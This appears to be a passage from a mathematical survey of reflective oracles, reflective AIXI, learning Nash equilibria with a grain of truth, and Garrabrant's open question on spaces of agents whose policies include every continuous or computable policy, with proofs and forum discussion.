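Leike and colleagues also prove that machines cannot use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem. A reflective oracle reports on the outputs of arbitrary machines, but if a machine never halts, the oracle may give any answer about it, so an answer of 1 does not show that the machine ever outputs anything.

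The same freedom makes some reflective oracles much less computable than others. Wyeth and colleagues show that, for a machine that never halts, any choice of completed probabilities can be extended to a full reflective oracle. Any probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle.

A forum post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, describes versions of reflective oracles that are computable because they only have to be right about machines that finish within a time limit. Letting each query set its own limit would not be enough to make them computable. A machine could simulate a long computation for n steps and, if the computation has not finished, query the oracle about itself with 2ⁿ in place of n. Each call would finish within its own limit, but the chain of calls would reveal the output of any program that halts, however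 long it takes.

The post solves this by fixing a limit at the start that applies to every later machine and query in the chain. Only finitely many machines can then refer to each other, so consistent answers exist for the same reason that finite games have equilibria. These oracles are still powerful enough that one query can reveal whether any m-bit string solves a puzzle, by asking whether a random m-bit string solves it with probability greater than half of 1/2ᵐ. The post only sketches the existence proof, though a commenter who pointed this out expected it to work.

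### An agent for every oracle-computable policy

Reflective oracles also provide a space of agents. Fix a reflective oracle O, let X be the set of machine descriptions, and let f(a)(b) be the completed probability that machine a outputs 1 when given b as input. The permitted policies are those whose values a machine with access to O can estimate to any precision.

Wyeth and colleagues prove results that give every permitted policy an agent in X. If a machine can estimate a policy's probabilities, another machine can toss coins to produce outputs with those probabilities. Conversely, every agent's policy is permitted, because a machine can find any completed probability by binary search, querying the oracle at 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The contrarian policy 1 − f(x)(x) therefore has an agent, which plays 1 with probability 1/2 when it observes itself.

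Every answer is an exact probability, and with a suitable oracle every policy is limit-computable. But unlike the agents in Scott's spaces, these agents respond to code, so they include CliqueBots.

This matters for discontinuous policies. With one query, an agent can play 0 if the observed agent x plays 1 on itself with probability above 1/2, and play 1 if that probability is below 1/2. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the result depends on how the oracle answers that query, so the agent may treat two observed agents differently even though they behave identically. The policy is a function of the observed agent's description, but it may not correspond to any function of that agent's behavior. The section after next covers other ways of replacing continuity with computability, including a theorem by Sam Eisenstat about reflective oracles.

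### Nash equilibria, and who chooses them

An agent can use the oracle to choose an action without working out its exact consequences. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries O(E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and we scale the utilities to 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which doesn't lower the agent's expected utility.

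An ordinary program cannot always make this comparison. If it calculates two utilities more and more precisely until they differ, it never stops when they are equal. This happens at the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, where the two actions must be equally good.

The world E can contain other agents of the same kind, each calling the same oracle about a world that contains the first agent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent plays heads with probability 1/2. Unlike agents with continuous policies, these agents can always play best replies.

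Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. There are three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or each tosses a fair coin. All three are compatible with the definition of a reflective oracle. The oracle determines which one the agents play, because nothing in their own reasoning selects one. Fallenstein agreed, when asked in the comments on *Topological truth predicates*, that the question "gets outsourced to the oracle".

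The agents must therefore share an oracle. If one uses an oracle that selects left and the other uses one that selects right, each will be wrong about the other. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for agents in general. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is strong because a shared oracle determines in advance how strangers will coordinate in every possible game.

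These agents also defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier game of taking $1 or giving $3, let action 1 be giving, and let an agent's utility be its winnings divided by the maximum of $4. The agent evaluates each action by its causal consequences, holding the other agent's action fixed. Giving leaves the agent $1 worse off whatever the other does, so u₁ − u₀ = −1/4 and E outputs 1 with probability 3/8. The oracle must therefore answer 0, and the agent takes the dollar, even when its opponent is an exact copy. Two copies get $1 each, although they would get $3 each if both gave.

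The proof-based FairBot avoids this outcome because its action depends on its opponent's. Jessica Taylor (2015), in *Forum Digest*, mentions an early attempt at a reflective agent that accounts for its similarity to others. Taylor considered the attempt unsatisfactory because the agent treated its decision as determining only the actions of exact copies.

### Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

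With a reflective oracle, Solomonoff induction can include itself among its hypotheses. A hypothesis is now a machine M that takes the bits seen so far and outputs the next one, possibly after calling the oracle. M may run forever, so Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replace it with a machine N that halts with probability 1.

N queries the oracle about M at 1/2 and tosses a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails it moves to 3/4 if the answer was 1 or to 1/4 if it was 0, and repeats the procedure, halving the step each time. If M's completed probability is 0.7, the answers at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875 are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. N returns the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability

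1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7

The answers are simply the binary digits of 0.7. N never outputs either bit with a lower probability than M does.

Reflective Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by first drawing a hypothesis at random according to the initial weights. It accepts the hypothesis with the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the bits seen so far, and otherwise draws again. Once it accepts one, it runs that hypothesis to get a next bit. The procedure is a machine that calls the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses.

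The predictions converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a machine with the oracle can produce, including the one that outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. In that environment, the prediction and the true probability both become 1/2. The earlier contradiction disappears because the environment is now random, so a correct prediction no longer has to be nearly certain.

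Reflective AIXI adds actions and rewards to this predictor. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### A solution to the grain of truth problem

Before reflective oracles, researchers knew only small classes of strategies with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until some round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to an opponent from this class is to cooperate until the opponent seems too likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. This reply is also in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, some best replies fall outside the class.

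Leike and colleagues used the class of all environments that machines with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. The oracle completes the probabilities of machines that may not halt. The class contains every computable environment. A weighted mixture of all its members, completed by the oracle, is also a member, and a machine with the oracle can compute a best policy for that mixture. Leike writes in a doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that a Bayesian agent with beliefs over this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

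Wyeth and colleagues give more complete proofs and correct the earlier account. Leike and colleagues had not constructed the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires, and had said that all players must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. The new paper also allows more than two actions. It has results for three situations:

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
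|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best replies | A Nash equilibrium exists that is optimal after every history |
| Their own payoffs in an infinitely repeated game, but not each other's strategies | Best replies to beliefs with a grain of truth | With probability 1, play eventually becomes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor whether other players exist | Thompson sampling | For each player, the probability of playing within ε of a best reply approaches 1 |

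In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The results cover any computable game with finitely many players, actions and observations, provided that players discount future rewards enough for the total to be finite. The repeated game also requires players to see each other's past actions. With a limit-computable oracle, all the strategies are limit-computable. The two learning results hold for any ε above 0, but they do not establish how long the players need.

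Type spaces allowed players of Matching Pennies to remain certain of each other's moves and be wrong forever. The grain of truth prevents this, because a player who gives some weight to the opponent's actual strategy will shift toward it as evidence accumulates.

This protection is not enough if players also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies. Ann, who wins if the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always plays heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. Bob could win every round by learning Ann's pattern. But suppose each player starts out almost sure that departing at all from their current strategy will bring a reward of 0 forever. Then neither thinks it worth experimenting, so they never discover that this belief is false, and they never approach an equilibrium.

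Thompson sampling forces players to explore. A player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for many rounds, and then draws again. By repeating this, it eventually explores as much as it needs to. Players still learn little about situations that never arise, so Leike and colleagues do not expect players to act optimally after every possible history.

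### Why earlier impossibility results do not apply

John Nachbar had proved that in games like Matching Pennies, no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions together:

- players learn to predict each other
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming actions
- for each randomized strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives at least some minimum probability
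- players always have a nearly best reply in the class

Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that the oracle-computable strategies violate the third condition. They list all machines as T₁, T₂ and so on, and construct a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle whether Tₜ plays 1 with probability above 1/2 and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, so in round t it takes an action that the new strategy is certain not to take.

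This also explains how players who choose best replies can randomize. Some deterministic strategy is always a best reply, but it is typically outside the class, because a machine that uses the oracle to compare two equally good actions may get a random answer.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. If we add a small random real number to each payoff in Matching Pennies, two actions will almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players will not randomize. But if they play deterministically and learn to predict each other, at least one of them could exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not include games with arbitrary real payoffs. They add that the oracle's choices for machines that never halt affect the players' beliefs, and can make the two actions' values exactly equal. This answers the objection,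 but it requires the oracle to balance both players' beliefs exactly.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI and its reflective version predict what they will observe and plan their own actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own future actions. At each step it picks the action with the best expected result, assuming that it will then act as it predicts. In arguing that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, they assumed that its policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but they gave no class for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that it holds for the class of oracle-computable policies, though they leave another technical assumption in the argument unproved.

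Meulemans and colleagues base their theory on self-prediction. Each agent predicts its own actions and observations together, so its choices can be evidence about other agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical copies, such an agent can reason that if it cooperates, its copy probably will too. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow causal decision theory, so they treat the copy's action as fixed and defect.

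The universal version of the theory combines a reflective oracle with a preference for simple universes. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the shared part. An agent that favors simple universes therefore expects others to resemble it to some degree before it has any evidence. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. But an agent can predict actions and observations together without being embedded. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that makes these joint predictions with the universal distribution, and set out to prove that it has the failures people commonly attribute to AIXI as an embedded agent.

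Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for their agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each acts optimally given its own beliefs, including those about that similarity. Agents with a grain of truth provably approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. This does not guarantee cooperation, because an agent that always defects gets no evidence about what its copy would do if it cooperated.

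## Garrabrant's question of 2017: can one space hold an agent for every continuous policy?

Reflective oracles give every oracle-computable policy an agent, but a small edit to an agent's code can completely change how others treat it. Garrabrant wanted agents whose responses change gradually. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, posted in March 2017, asks whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection

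f : X → [0, 1]^X

where [0, 1]^X is the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. A space with such a map has the converse Lawvere property. Garrabrant credits Qiaochu Yuan with asking the same question three years earlier.

Each policy f(a) must be continuous. The map f must also be continuous, so that similar agents have similar policies. Garrabrant requires this because the other agents respond continuously to agents, and any continuous response to a policy should count as a continuous response to the agent that has it.

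Some spaces X have no suitable notion of closeness between policies. For these spaces, one can instead ask for a table whose entry f(a)(b) is continuous in a and b together and whose rows include every continuous policy.

Garrabrant mainly wanted to find a space of agents that is rich and gives exact probabilities, but there was also a motive from pure mathematics. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from the n-dimensional cube [0, 1]ⁿ to itself has a fixed point. Mathematicians use it and its relatives, such as Kakutani's theorem, to prove that Nash equilibria and reflective oracles exist. Lawvere's theorem has a separate family of consequences, including Cantor's theorem and Löb's theorem. If a space X had the converse Lawvere property, Lawvere's theorem would immediately imply the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, so the two families would have a common source.

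### Why the usual objections fail

Cantor's argument does not rule out such a space. It needs a continuous map from the set of outputs to itself with no fixed point, but every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

Counting does not rule out such a space either. A continuous function from [0, 1] to itself is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are exactly as many of these functions as there are points in [0, 1]. So if X is [0, 1], one can match agents with continuous policies one to one, and the difficulty is making that matching continuous.

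In the comments on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Stuart Armstrong described one way this goes wrong. A space-filling curve passes through every point of an infinite-dimensional cube, so a point of [0, 1] can encode a list of responses to all rational opponents. Some subset Y of [0, 1] then encodes every continuous policy toward [0, 1]. But if the agents are only the points of Y, more policies become continuous, and those need agents too. If Y leaves out 1/2, for example, a policy can jump there and still be continuous on Y.

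If the outputs lie on a circle instead of an interval, Lawvere's theorem does rule out every X, because a half-turn of the circle has no fixed point. Garrabrant suggests using this to check proposed constructions quickly, since any that would work equally well for a circle must contain a mistake.

### Why f cannot be a homeomorphism

Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism, a continuous bijection whose inverse is also continuous. Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible.

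Suppose f is a homeomorphism, and let t be a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. In Lawvere's proof, a is the agent with the policy h(x) = t(f(x)(x)), and f(a)(a) is a fixed point of t. The policy h depends continuously on t. Because the inverse of f is continuous, a also depends continuously on t, and so does the fixed point. This gives a continuous rule for choosing a fixed point of every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself.

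No such rule exists, as the responses close to copying have already shown. A simpler example will be useful below. For each number s between −1 and 1, let

t_s(y) = max(0, min(1, y + s))

This map is the identity when s = 0. Its only fixed point is 0 for every negative s and 1 for every positive s, so the fixed point has to jump as s passes 0.

*Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik, 2013) gives a similar example and extends it to many other spaces. If a convex subset of a Banach space (a complete space of vectors with lengths) has more than one point, it does not allow a continuous choice of fixed points. Some spaces built from finite ordered sets do allow one. So do Scott's domains, because the least fixed point of a continuous map depends continuously on the map. Eisenstat's argument therefore does not apply to D∞.

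The argument uses only a continuous way to pick an agent for each policy, so it rules out any f with a continuous right inverse. It does not rule out a surjection, but it shows that under a surjection, two agents could have nearly the same policy and still be far apart in X. For example, consider agents that do what the observed agent would do on observing itself, plus a small bias s. Agents with biases −0.001 and 0.001 treat every opponent almost identically, but the first must play 0 on observing itself and the second must play 1.

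### Reflexive domains do not help

A commenter, Marcello, pointed out that finding a reflexive domain with [0, 1] as a retract would be enough, by the argument in the opening section. Another commenter, jessicata, recommended looking in domain theory, where Scott had already found spaces isomorphic to their own function spaces.

This does not work, because every continuous map from a domain with a bottom element to [0, 1] is constant, for the same reason as with D∞. The domain cannot serve as X directly either. Every continuous policy would be constant, and because the map a ↦ f(a)(⊥) is also constant, all the agents would have the same policy.

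Removing ⊥ makes no difference. If x ⊑ y, every open set containing x also contains y, so r(x) = r(y). The domain splits into parts, where two points belong to the same part if a chain of comparisons links them, and r is constant on each part. Each part is open, so a continuous copy of the interval lies within one part, and r sends the whole copy to one number.

The argument about fixed points gives a more general result. Suppose that X is a reflexive object, so that a continuous map lam chooses a point to represent each continuous self-map of X. Lawvere's proof then provides a continuous choice Y(g) of a fixed point for every self-map g. If [0, 1] were a retract of X, with maps s into X and r back, then

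r(Y(s ∘ t ∘ r))

would be a fixed point of t, and it would depend continuously on t. The maps t_s show that this is impossible. So Marcello's suggestion can succeed only if X has a surjection onto its self-maps without a continuous right inverse, and the standard models of the lambda calculus all have one. Using intervals as outputs avoids the problem, but then some answers are no longer definite.

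### Agents at measurable distances

Other commenters tried to rule out particular kinds of space. David Simmons proved that no uniformly continuous table on a metric space has every uniformly continuous policy as a row. A metric space has a distance between any two agents, and a map is uniformly continuous if, for each margin of error in the output, a single margin of error in the input works everywhere. Alex Mennen collected Simmons's proofs, which had gone through several corrections, in a comment on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*.

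This result has a very short proof. Since the table is uniformly continuous, there is a distance δ such that if b and c are less than δ apart, every agent's responses to b and c differ by less than 1/2. Suppose there are two different agents b and c less than δ apart. The policy

g(x) = min(1, d(x, b)/d(b, c))

is uniformly continuous. It gives 0 for b and 1 for c, so no agent has it. If there are no such agents b and c, then any two agents are at least δ apart. In that case every function is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's argument applies.

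Simmons interprets this as a limit on resources. An agent can distinguish its inputs with only limited precision, and some policies require more. The metric space of agents described earlier avoids the problem by permitting only policies with Lipschitz constant at most ½, which excludes g whenever b and c are different agents.

Ordinary continuity is less demanding, since some agents can be much more sensitive than others. For example, let the agents be the real numbers, and let f(a)(b) = |sin(ab)|. Near b = 0, agent 10 reacts about ten times as sharply as agent 1, and there is no upper limit on how sharply an agent can react. Now consider the policy

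g(b) = min(1, √|b|)

Agent a's response to b is at most |ab|, which is less than √|b| when 0 < |b| < 1/a². So no agent has the policy g, which has infinite slope at 0, where every agent's sensitivity is finite.

The same idea rules out every metric space that is a union of countably many compact pieces K₁, K₂, K₃, …, each containing the one before.

1. If all agents are isolated from each other, every policy is continuous and Cantor's argument applies. Otherwise, some sequence of different agents y₁, y₂, … converges to an agent y that is not in the sequence.
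2. Since K₁ is compact, all its agents settle down at a common rate as their opponents approach y. The same is true of each Kₙ. So for each n we can pick an agent zₙ from the sequence, further along than the ones already picked, such that every agent in Kₙ treats zₙ and y within 1/n of each other.
3. Let g(y) = 0 and g(zₙ) = 1/n. These values shrink to 0, so by Tietze's extension theorem we can extend g to a continuous policy on all of X.
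4. Every agent belongs to some Kₙ. Its responses to zₙ and y differ by less than 1/n, but those of g differ by exactly 1/n. So no agent has the policy g.

In 2019 Armstrong proved a somewhat more general version of this, which covers all manifolds (spaces that look like ordinary n-dimensional space near each point) and all countable unions of manifolds inside a metric space. Armstrong's proof uses Baire's theorem, by which countably many closed sets cannot fill a complete metric space if none of them contains an open ball. Compact sets of policies contain no open ball. Armstrong had earlier suggested that the real line with the whole numbers removed might have the converse Lawvere property, but withdrew the idea after finding this proof.

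### Agents as strings, and all Polish spaces

Now suppose that an agent is an infinite sequence of whole numbers, and that two agents are close if they agree on a long initial part. Countably many compact pieces cannot cover this space, called ℕ^ℕ, so the previous argument does not apply. But a version of the contrarian does cause a contradiction here.

The rounded contrarian reads the observed agent x one number at a time. It stops as soon as the numbers it has read guarantee either that f(x)(x) is above 1/3 or that f(x)(x) is below 2/3. It plays 0 if they guarantee that f(x)(x) is above 1/3, and 1 otherwise. Because f(x)(x) is continuous, the contrarian always stops after finitely many numbers, so its policy is continuous too. Suppose some agent c has this policy.

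- If c plays 0 on observing itself, then f(c)(c) is above 1/3. But f(c)(c) is 0.
- If c plays 1 on observing itself, then f(c)(c) is below 2/3. But f(c)(c) is 1.

So no agent has this policy. The trick works for strings because a string has a standard order, so reading it always gives the same result. It does not work if the agents are the points of [0, 1], because the same point has many sequences of approximations, and reading one might lead to 0 while reading another leads to 1.

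Simmons's last theorem ruled out locally compact Polish spaces. A Polish space has a complete metric and countably many points that approximate all the others. It is locally compact if every point has a compact neighborhood. Mennen observed that this "almost" settles the question for Polish spaces, but the theorem does not cover those that are not locally compact, such as infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

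Two classical theorems close this gap. Every non-empty Polish space is a continuous image of ℕ^ℕ, and Witold Hurewicz proved that a Polish space contains a closed copy of ℕ^ℕ unless it is a union of countably many compact subsets.

We have already ruled out spaces that are such a union, so let X be any other Polish space and suppose it has the table we want. Let Z be a closed copy of ℕ^ℕ inside X, and let π be a continuous map from Z onto X. For any two points z and w of Z, define

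g(z)(w) = f(π(z))(w)

By Tietze's theorem, any continuous policy toward the agents in Z extends to a continuous policy on X, which belongs to some agent a. Since π maps Z onto X, a = π(z) for some z in Z, and the original policy is row z of the new table. Every continuous policy on Z therefore belongs to an agent in Z. The rounded contrarian shows that this is impossible, so no Polish space has the converse Lawvere property.

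This covers most of the cases that matter for embedded agents. Mennen points out that Polish spaces are the topological setting with a good notion of computability, because a machine can approximate any point using a countable list of simpler ones. Any space with the converse Lawvere property would have agents that we cannot describe in this way.

### McCallum's argument for all spaces

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, argues that no topological space has the property if [0, 1]^X has a suitable topology. McCallum had earlier announced a positive answer in the comments on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, but withdrew it after Mennen found a problem.

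The negative proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose that a space A and a surjection q from A to [0, 1]^A exist.

1. Use set theory to replace A and q with versions that one can encode in a countable structure.
2. Choose a collection S of sets of numbers that contains this code and is closed under computation, but in which weak König's lemma fails. This lemma says that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path.
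3. Use a construction of the logician Stephen Simpson to find a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself that is in S but has no fixed point in S.
4. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so when one applies it inside S, it should produce a fixed point in S. This is a contradiction.

Step 3 does not work in one dimension. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) explains that computable maps without computable fixed points exist only in dimension two and above. In dimension one, Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to the intermediate value theorem, which is weaker than weak König's lemma.

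Every map t in S has a fixed point in S. If t fixes some rational number, that number is in S. Otherwise, t(r) − r is nonzero for every rational r, so a program can find its sign by calculating it precisely enough. The sign is positive at 0 and negative at 1. The program checks the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats. These intervals shrink to a fixed point that is computable from t and so belongs to S. The map that step 3 requires therefore does not exist, and McCallum's proof fails as written.

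Replacing the interval with a square would supply the maps for step 3, but the theorem would then be about policies that output points of a square. A surjection onto [0, 1]^A does not obviously give a surjection onto the space of those policies.

No single program can find a fixed point of every continuous map on [0, 1]. The method above has two cases, and no program can decide which one applies. Given better and better approximations to the identity map, a program would have to commit to a rough answer at some point. The approximations it has received by then also fit t_s for tiny s on either side of 0, and the fixed points for positive and negative s are at opposite ends of the interval. Eisenstat's argument, used again here, rules out a uniform way of going from policies to agents, but a surjection does not have to supply one.

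### McCallum's two topologies

McCallum also proposes a substitute in which the agents have one topology when they act and another when others observe them. Each agent is a string of 0s and 1s whose length is ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. In the space A″, a basic open set fixes finitely many bits. In A′, which has the same points, it fixes a countable initial part of the string, so A′ has the finer topology. The substitute is a continuous surjection from A′ to [0, 1]^A″, or more generally to the continuous maps from A″ to any closed ball.

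Such a surjection is easy to find. A continuous policy on A″ depends on only countably many bits, and there are as many of these policies as there are infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Any one-to-one pairing of strings with policies gives a surjection that sends each agent to the policy paired with its first infinite run of bits. This map is continuous on A′ because the agents that share all those bits form an open set. But two agents that agree on a million bits and then differ can have unrelated policies, which is what Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

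Deriving Brouwer's theorem from this requires a further condition, because the policy t(f(x)(x)) in Lawvere's proof must be continuous on A″ to be among the permitted policies. McCallum therefore requires that, for any continuous function of an agent's policy and its position in A″, the function's value be continuous on A″, not just on A′, as the agent varies. Higuchi states this condition in the October 2026 edition of the survey and notes that it does not follow from the existence of a continuous surjection, but does not reproduce McCallum's proofs.

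When the outputs are in [0, 1], no surjection can meet this condition. For any policy q, the largest difference between f(a) and q over all opponents is a continuous function of the policy f(a), so by the condition it must be a continuous function of a on A″. Since this holds for every q, f itself is continuous on A″. A″ is compact, so the set of policies that f reaches must be compact too. But the set of all continuous policies is not compact, so f must miss some policy. To see that it is not compact, note that for each n there is a policy that plays the nth bit of the observed agent. Any two of these policies are at distance 1, so no finite list of policies comes close to all of them.

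If every continuous policy has an agent, then f(x)(x) cannot be continuous on A″, which is the only continuity Lawvere's proof uses. The rounded contrarian shows this. Suppose f(x)(x) is continuous. Because A″ is compact, a fixed finite set of bits determines f(x)(x) to within 1/6 for every x. A policy that reads those bits and plays 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, is continuous on A″, but no agent can have it.

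No published repair or independent check of McCallum's theorem appears to exist as of December 2026. Garrabrant's question therefore seems open for non-Polish spaces.

### Is continuity the right requirement?

Even a positive answer would have given agents that cannot play Matching Pennies perfectly, since the best reply is discontinuous.

They can come close, however. Suppose each player stakes $1, and our agent wins if the coins match. If the opponent plays heads with probability p and our agent replies with heads with probability r, the agent's expected winnings are

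(2p − 1)(2r − 1)

dollars. Let r rise from 0 to 1 along a straight line of slope k centered on p = 1/2. Compared with the best reply, the agent then loses at most 1/(4k) dollars per game. With k = 25 this is one cent. The loss is serious only if there is a limit on how steep policies can be. In the metric space of agents with Lipschitz constant ½, it can reach 50 cents.

Simmons and Mennen disagreed about which kind of continuity an agent should have. Simmons thought that general topological spaces are rarely the right model for real situations. Ordinary continuity guarantees that small enough changes in the input have small effects, but how small the changes must be can depend on the input. Uniform continuity gives one threshold that works for all inputs. Simmons suggested that this threshold could also measure an agent's ability, since a more powerful agent can respond to finer differences.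 Simmons also argued that everything has to be computable in practice, and that metric spaces with uniform continuity are a natural setting for that.

Mennen replied that uniform continuity neither implies computability nor follows from it. A constant function whose value is an uncomputable number is uniformly continuous, but no program can compute it. The function sin(1/x) is computable for x between 0 and 1, but it is not uniformly continuous because it oscillates faster and faster near 0. Ordinary continuity matches computability much better, since every computable function is continuous and every continuous function is computable with some oracle.

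Simmons answered that a program can compute a uniformly continuous function given the function's values on a countable dense set and the estimate of how sensitive the function is. Mennen pointed out that a computable estimate at each point is enough, which does not require uniform continuity. The two did not fully agree, but Mennen later gave a good reason to care about the uniform version. If an agent must be able to compute its response to a given precision with a fixed amount of computation, no matter whom it observes, its policy has to be uniformly continuous.

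Simmons also calculated how many bits richness requires when agents have limited precision. Suppose agents are infinite strings of bits, and consider the deterministic policies that depend only on the first n bits of the observed agent. There are 2ⁿ possible beginnings, and so 2^(2ⁿ) policies. To give each policy an agent, the part of an agent's string that determines its behavior must have at least 2ⁿ bits. If agents read 10 bits of each other, they need at least 1,024 bits to encode their own policies. If they read 20 bits, they need more than a million. A rich space of agents is therefore possible, but each agent sees only a tiny part of what determines the others' behavior.

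Mennen's comparison also suggests that, if continuity is attractive mainly because computable functions are continuous, one could require computability directly. In the original post, Garrabrant invited work on similar questions and gave a computability condition on the policies as an example. Eisenstat's theorem on reflective oracles and Bauer and Hanson's countable reals both take this approach.

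## Answers that replace continuity with computability, 2017 to 2026

Suppose the agents are programs, numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., so that a policy is a function from the natural numbers to [0, 1]. We can then require policies to be computable instead of continuous. Garrabrant's question becomes whether one computable table f can have every computable policy among its rows.

For ordinary randomizing programs, it cannot. If a program halts with probability 1, we can calculate its output probabilities to any precision by following more and more of its possible coin tosses. A rounded contrarian can therefore estimate f(n)(n) to within 1/6, play 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2, and play 1 otherwise. When it plays 0, f(n)(n) is at least 1/3, and when it plays 1, f(n)(n) is below 2/3, so its policy differs from that of every agent n.

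This contrarian leads to a contradiction only if a borderline probability gives the same estimate every time. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by giving random answers in borderline cases. A construction from 2004 avoids it without randomness by requiring programs to work with every description of the same numbers.

### One table for all oracle-computable policies

A reflective oracle O answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that can call O. A policy g is O-computable if some machine that can call O halts with probability 1 on every input n and outputs 1 with probability g(n). *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) proved that for every reflective oracle O, there is an O-computable table f that has every O-computable policy as a row.

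The main difficulty is that any list of all machines includes some that never halt, and these leave blanks in the table. Eisenstat fills the blanks with a "totalizing" lemma. An ordinary computable function τ rewrites each machine i as a machine τ(i) that halts with probability 1 on every input. On each input, τ(i) is at least as likely as machine i to output 0, and likewise for 1.

The new machine uses the binary search from reflective Solomonoff induction, querying the oracle about machine i at the midpoint of a shrinking interval. After each query, it stops with probability 1/2 and outputs the oracle's latest answer.

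Suppose machine i outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, and the oracle's answers about it switch from 1 to 0 at 0.6. The last two columns give the total probability that τ(i) has produced each output by the end of the step:

| Interval | Query | Answer | Has output 1 | Has output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
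| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| [0.5, 0.625] | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |

After each step, the probability of having output 1 equals the lower end of the next interval, and the probability of having output 0 equals 1 minus that interval's upper end. The intervals shrink to 0.6, so τ(i) outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Each probability is at least as large as machine i's probability of the same output.

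This holds in general because an oracle answer of 0 at q guarantees that machine i outputs 1 with probability at most q, and an answer of 1 at p guarantees that it outputs 0 with probability at most 1 − p. So if the intervals shrink to v, machine i outputs 1 with probability at most v and 0 with probability at most 1 − v.

The theorem now follows. Let f(i)(n) be the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n. If machine i already halts with probability 1 and carries out the policy g, its two output probabilities add to 1, so τ cannot raise either, and therefore f(i) = g.

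The rounded contrarian no longer causes a contradiction. If an agent plays 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer either 0 or 1 to a query at 1/2. If it answers 1, all later answers in the binary search are 0, and if it answers 0, they are all 1. The two sequences give the two binary expansions of 1/2, 0.1000… and 0.0111…. A machine that acts on the first digit therefore acts at random, and a contrarian of this kind can consistently play 1 with probability 1/2.

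A commenter pointed out that the theorem resembles the existence of a universal Turing machine more than a converse to Lawvere's theorem, and Eisenstat agreed. Kurt Gödel had called it "a kind of miracle" that the diagonal argument does not rule out universal machines. Eisenstat's table has no blank entries, unlike the table of an ordinary universal machine.

### Policies that depend on who the agent is

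Having an agent for every policy is not quite enough to build a FairBot. This richness condition implies that for any agent A, there is an agent A′ that treats each opponent B as B treats A. But a FairBot has to treat each B as B treats the FairBot itself, so A′ would have to be the same agent as A.

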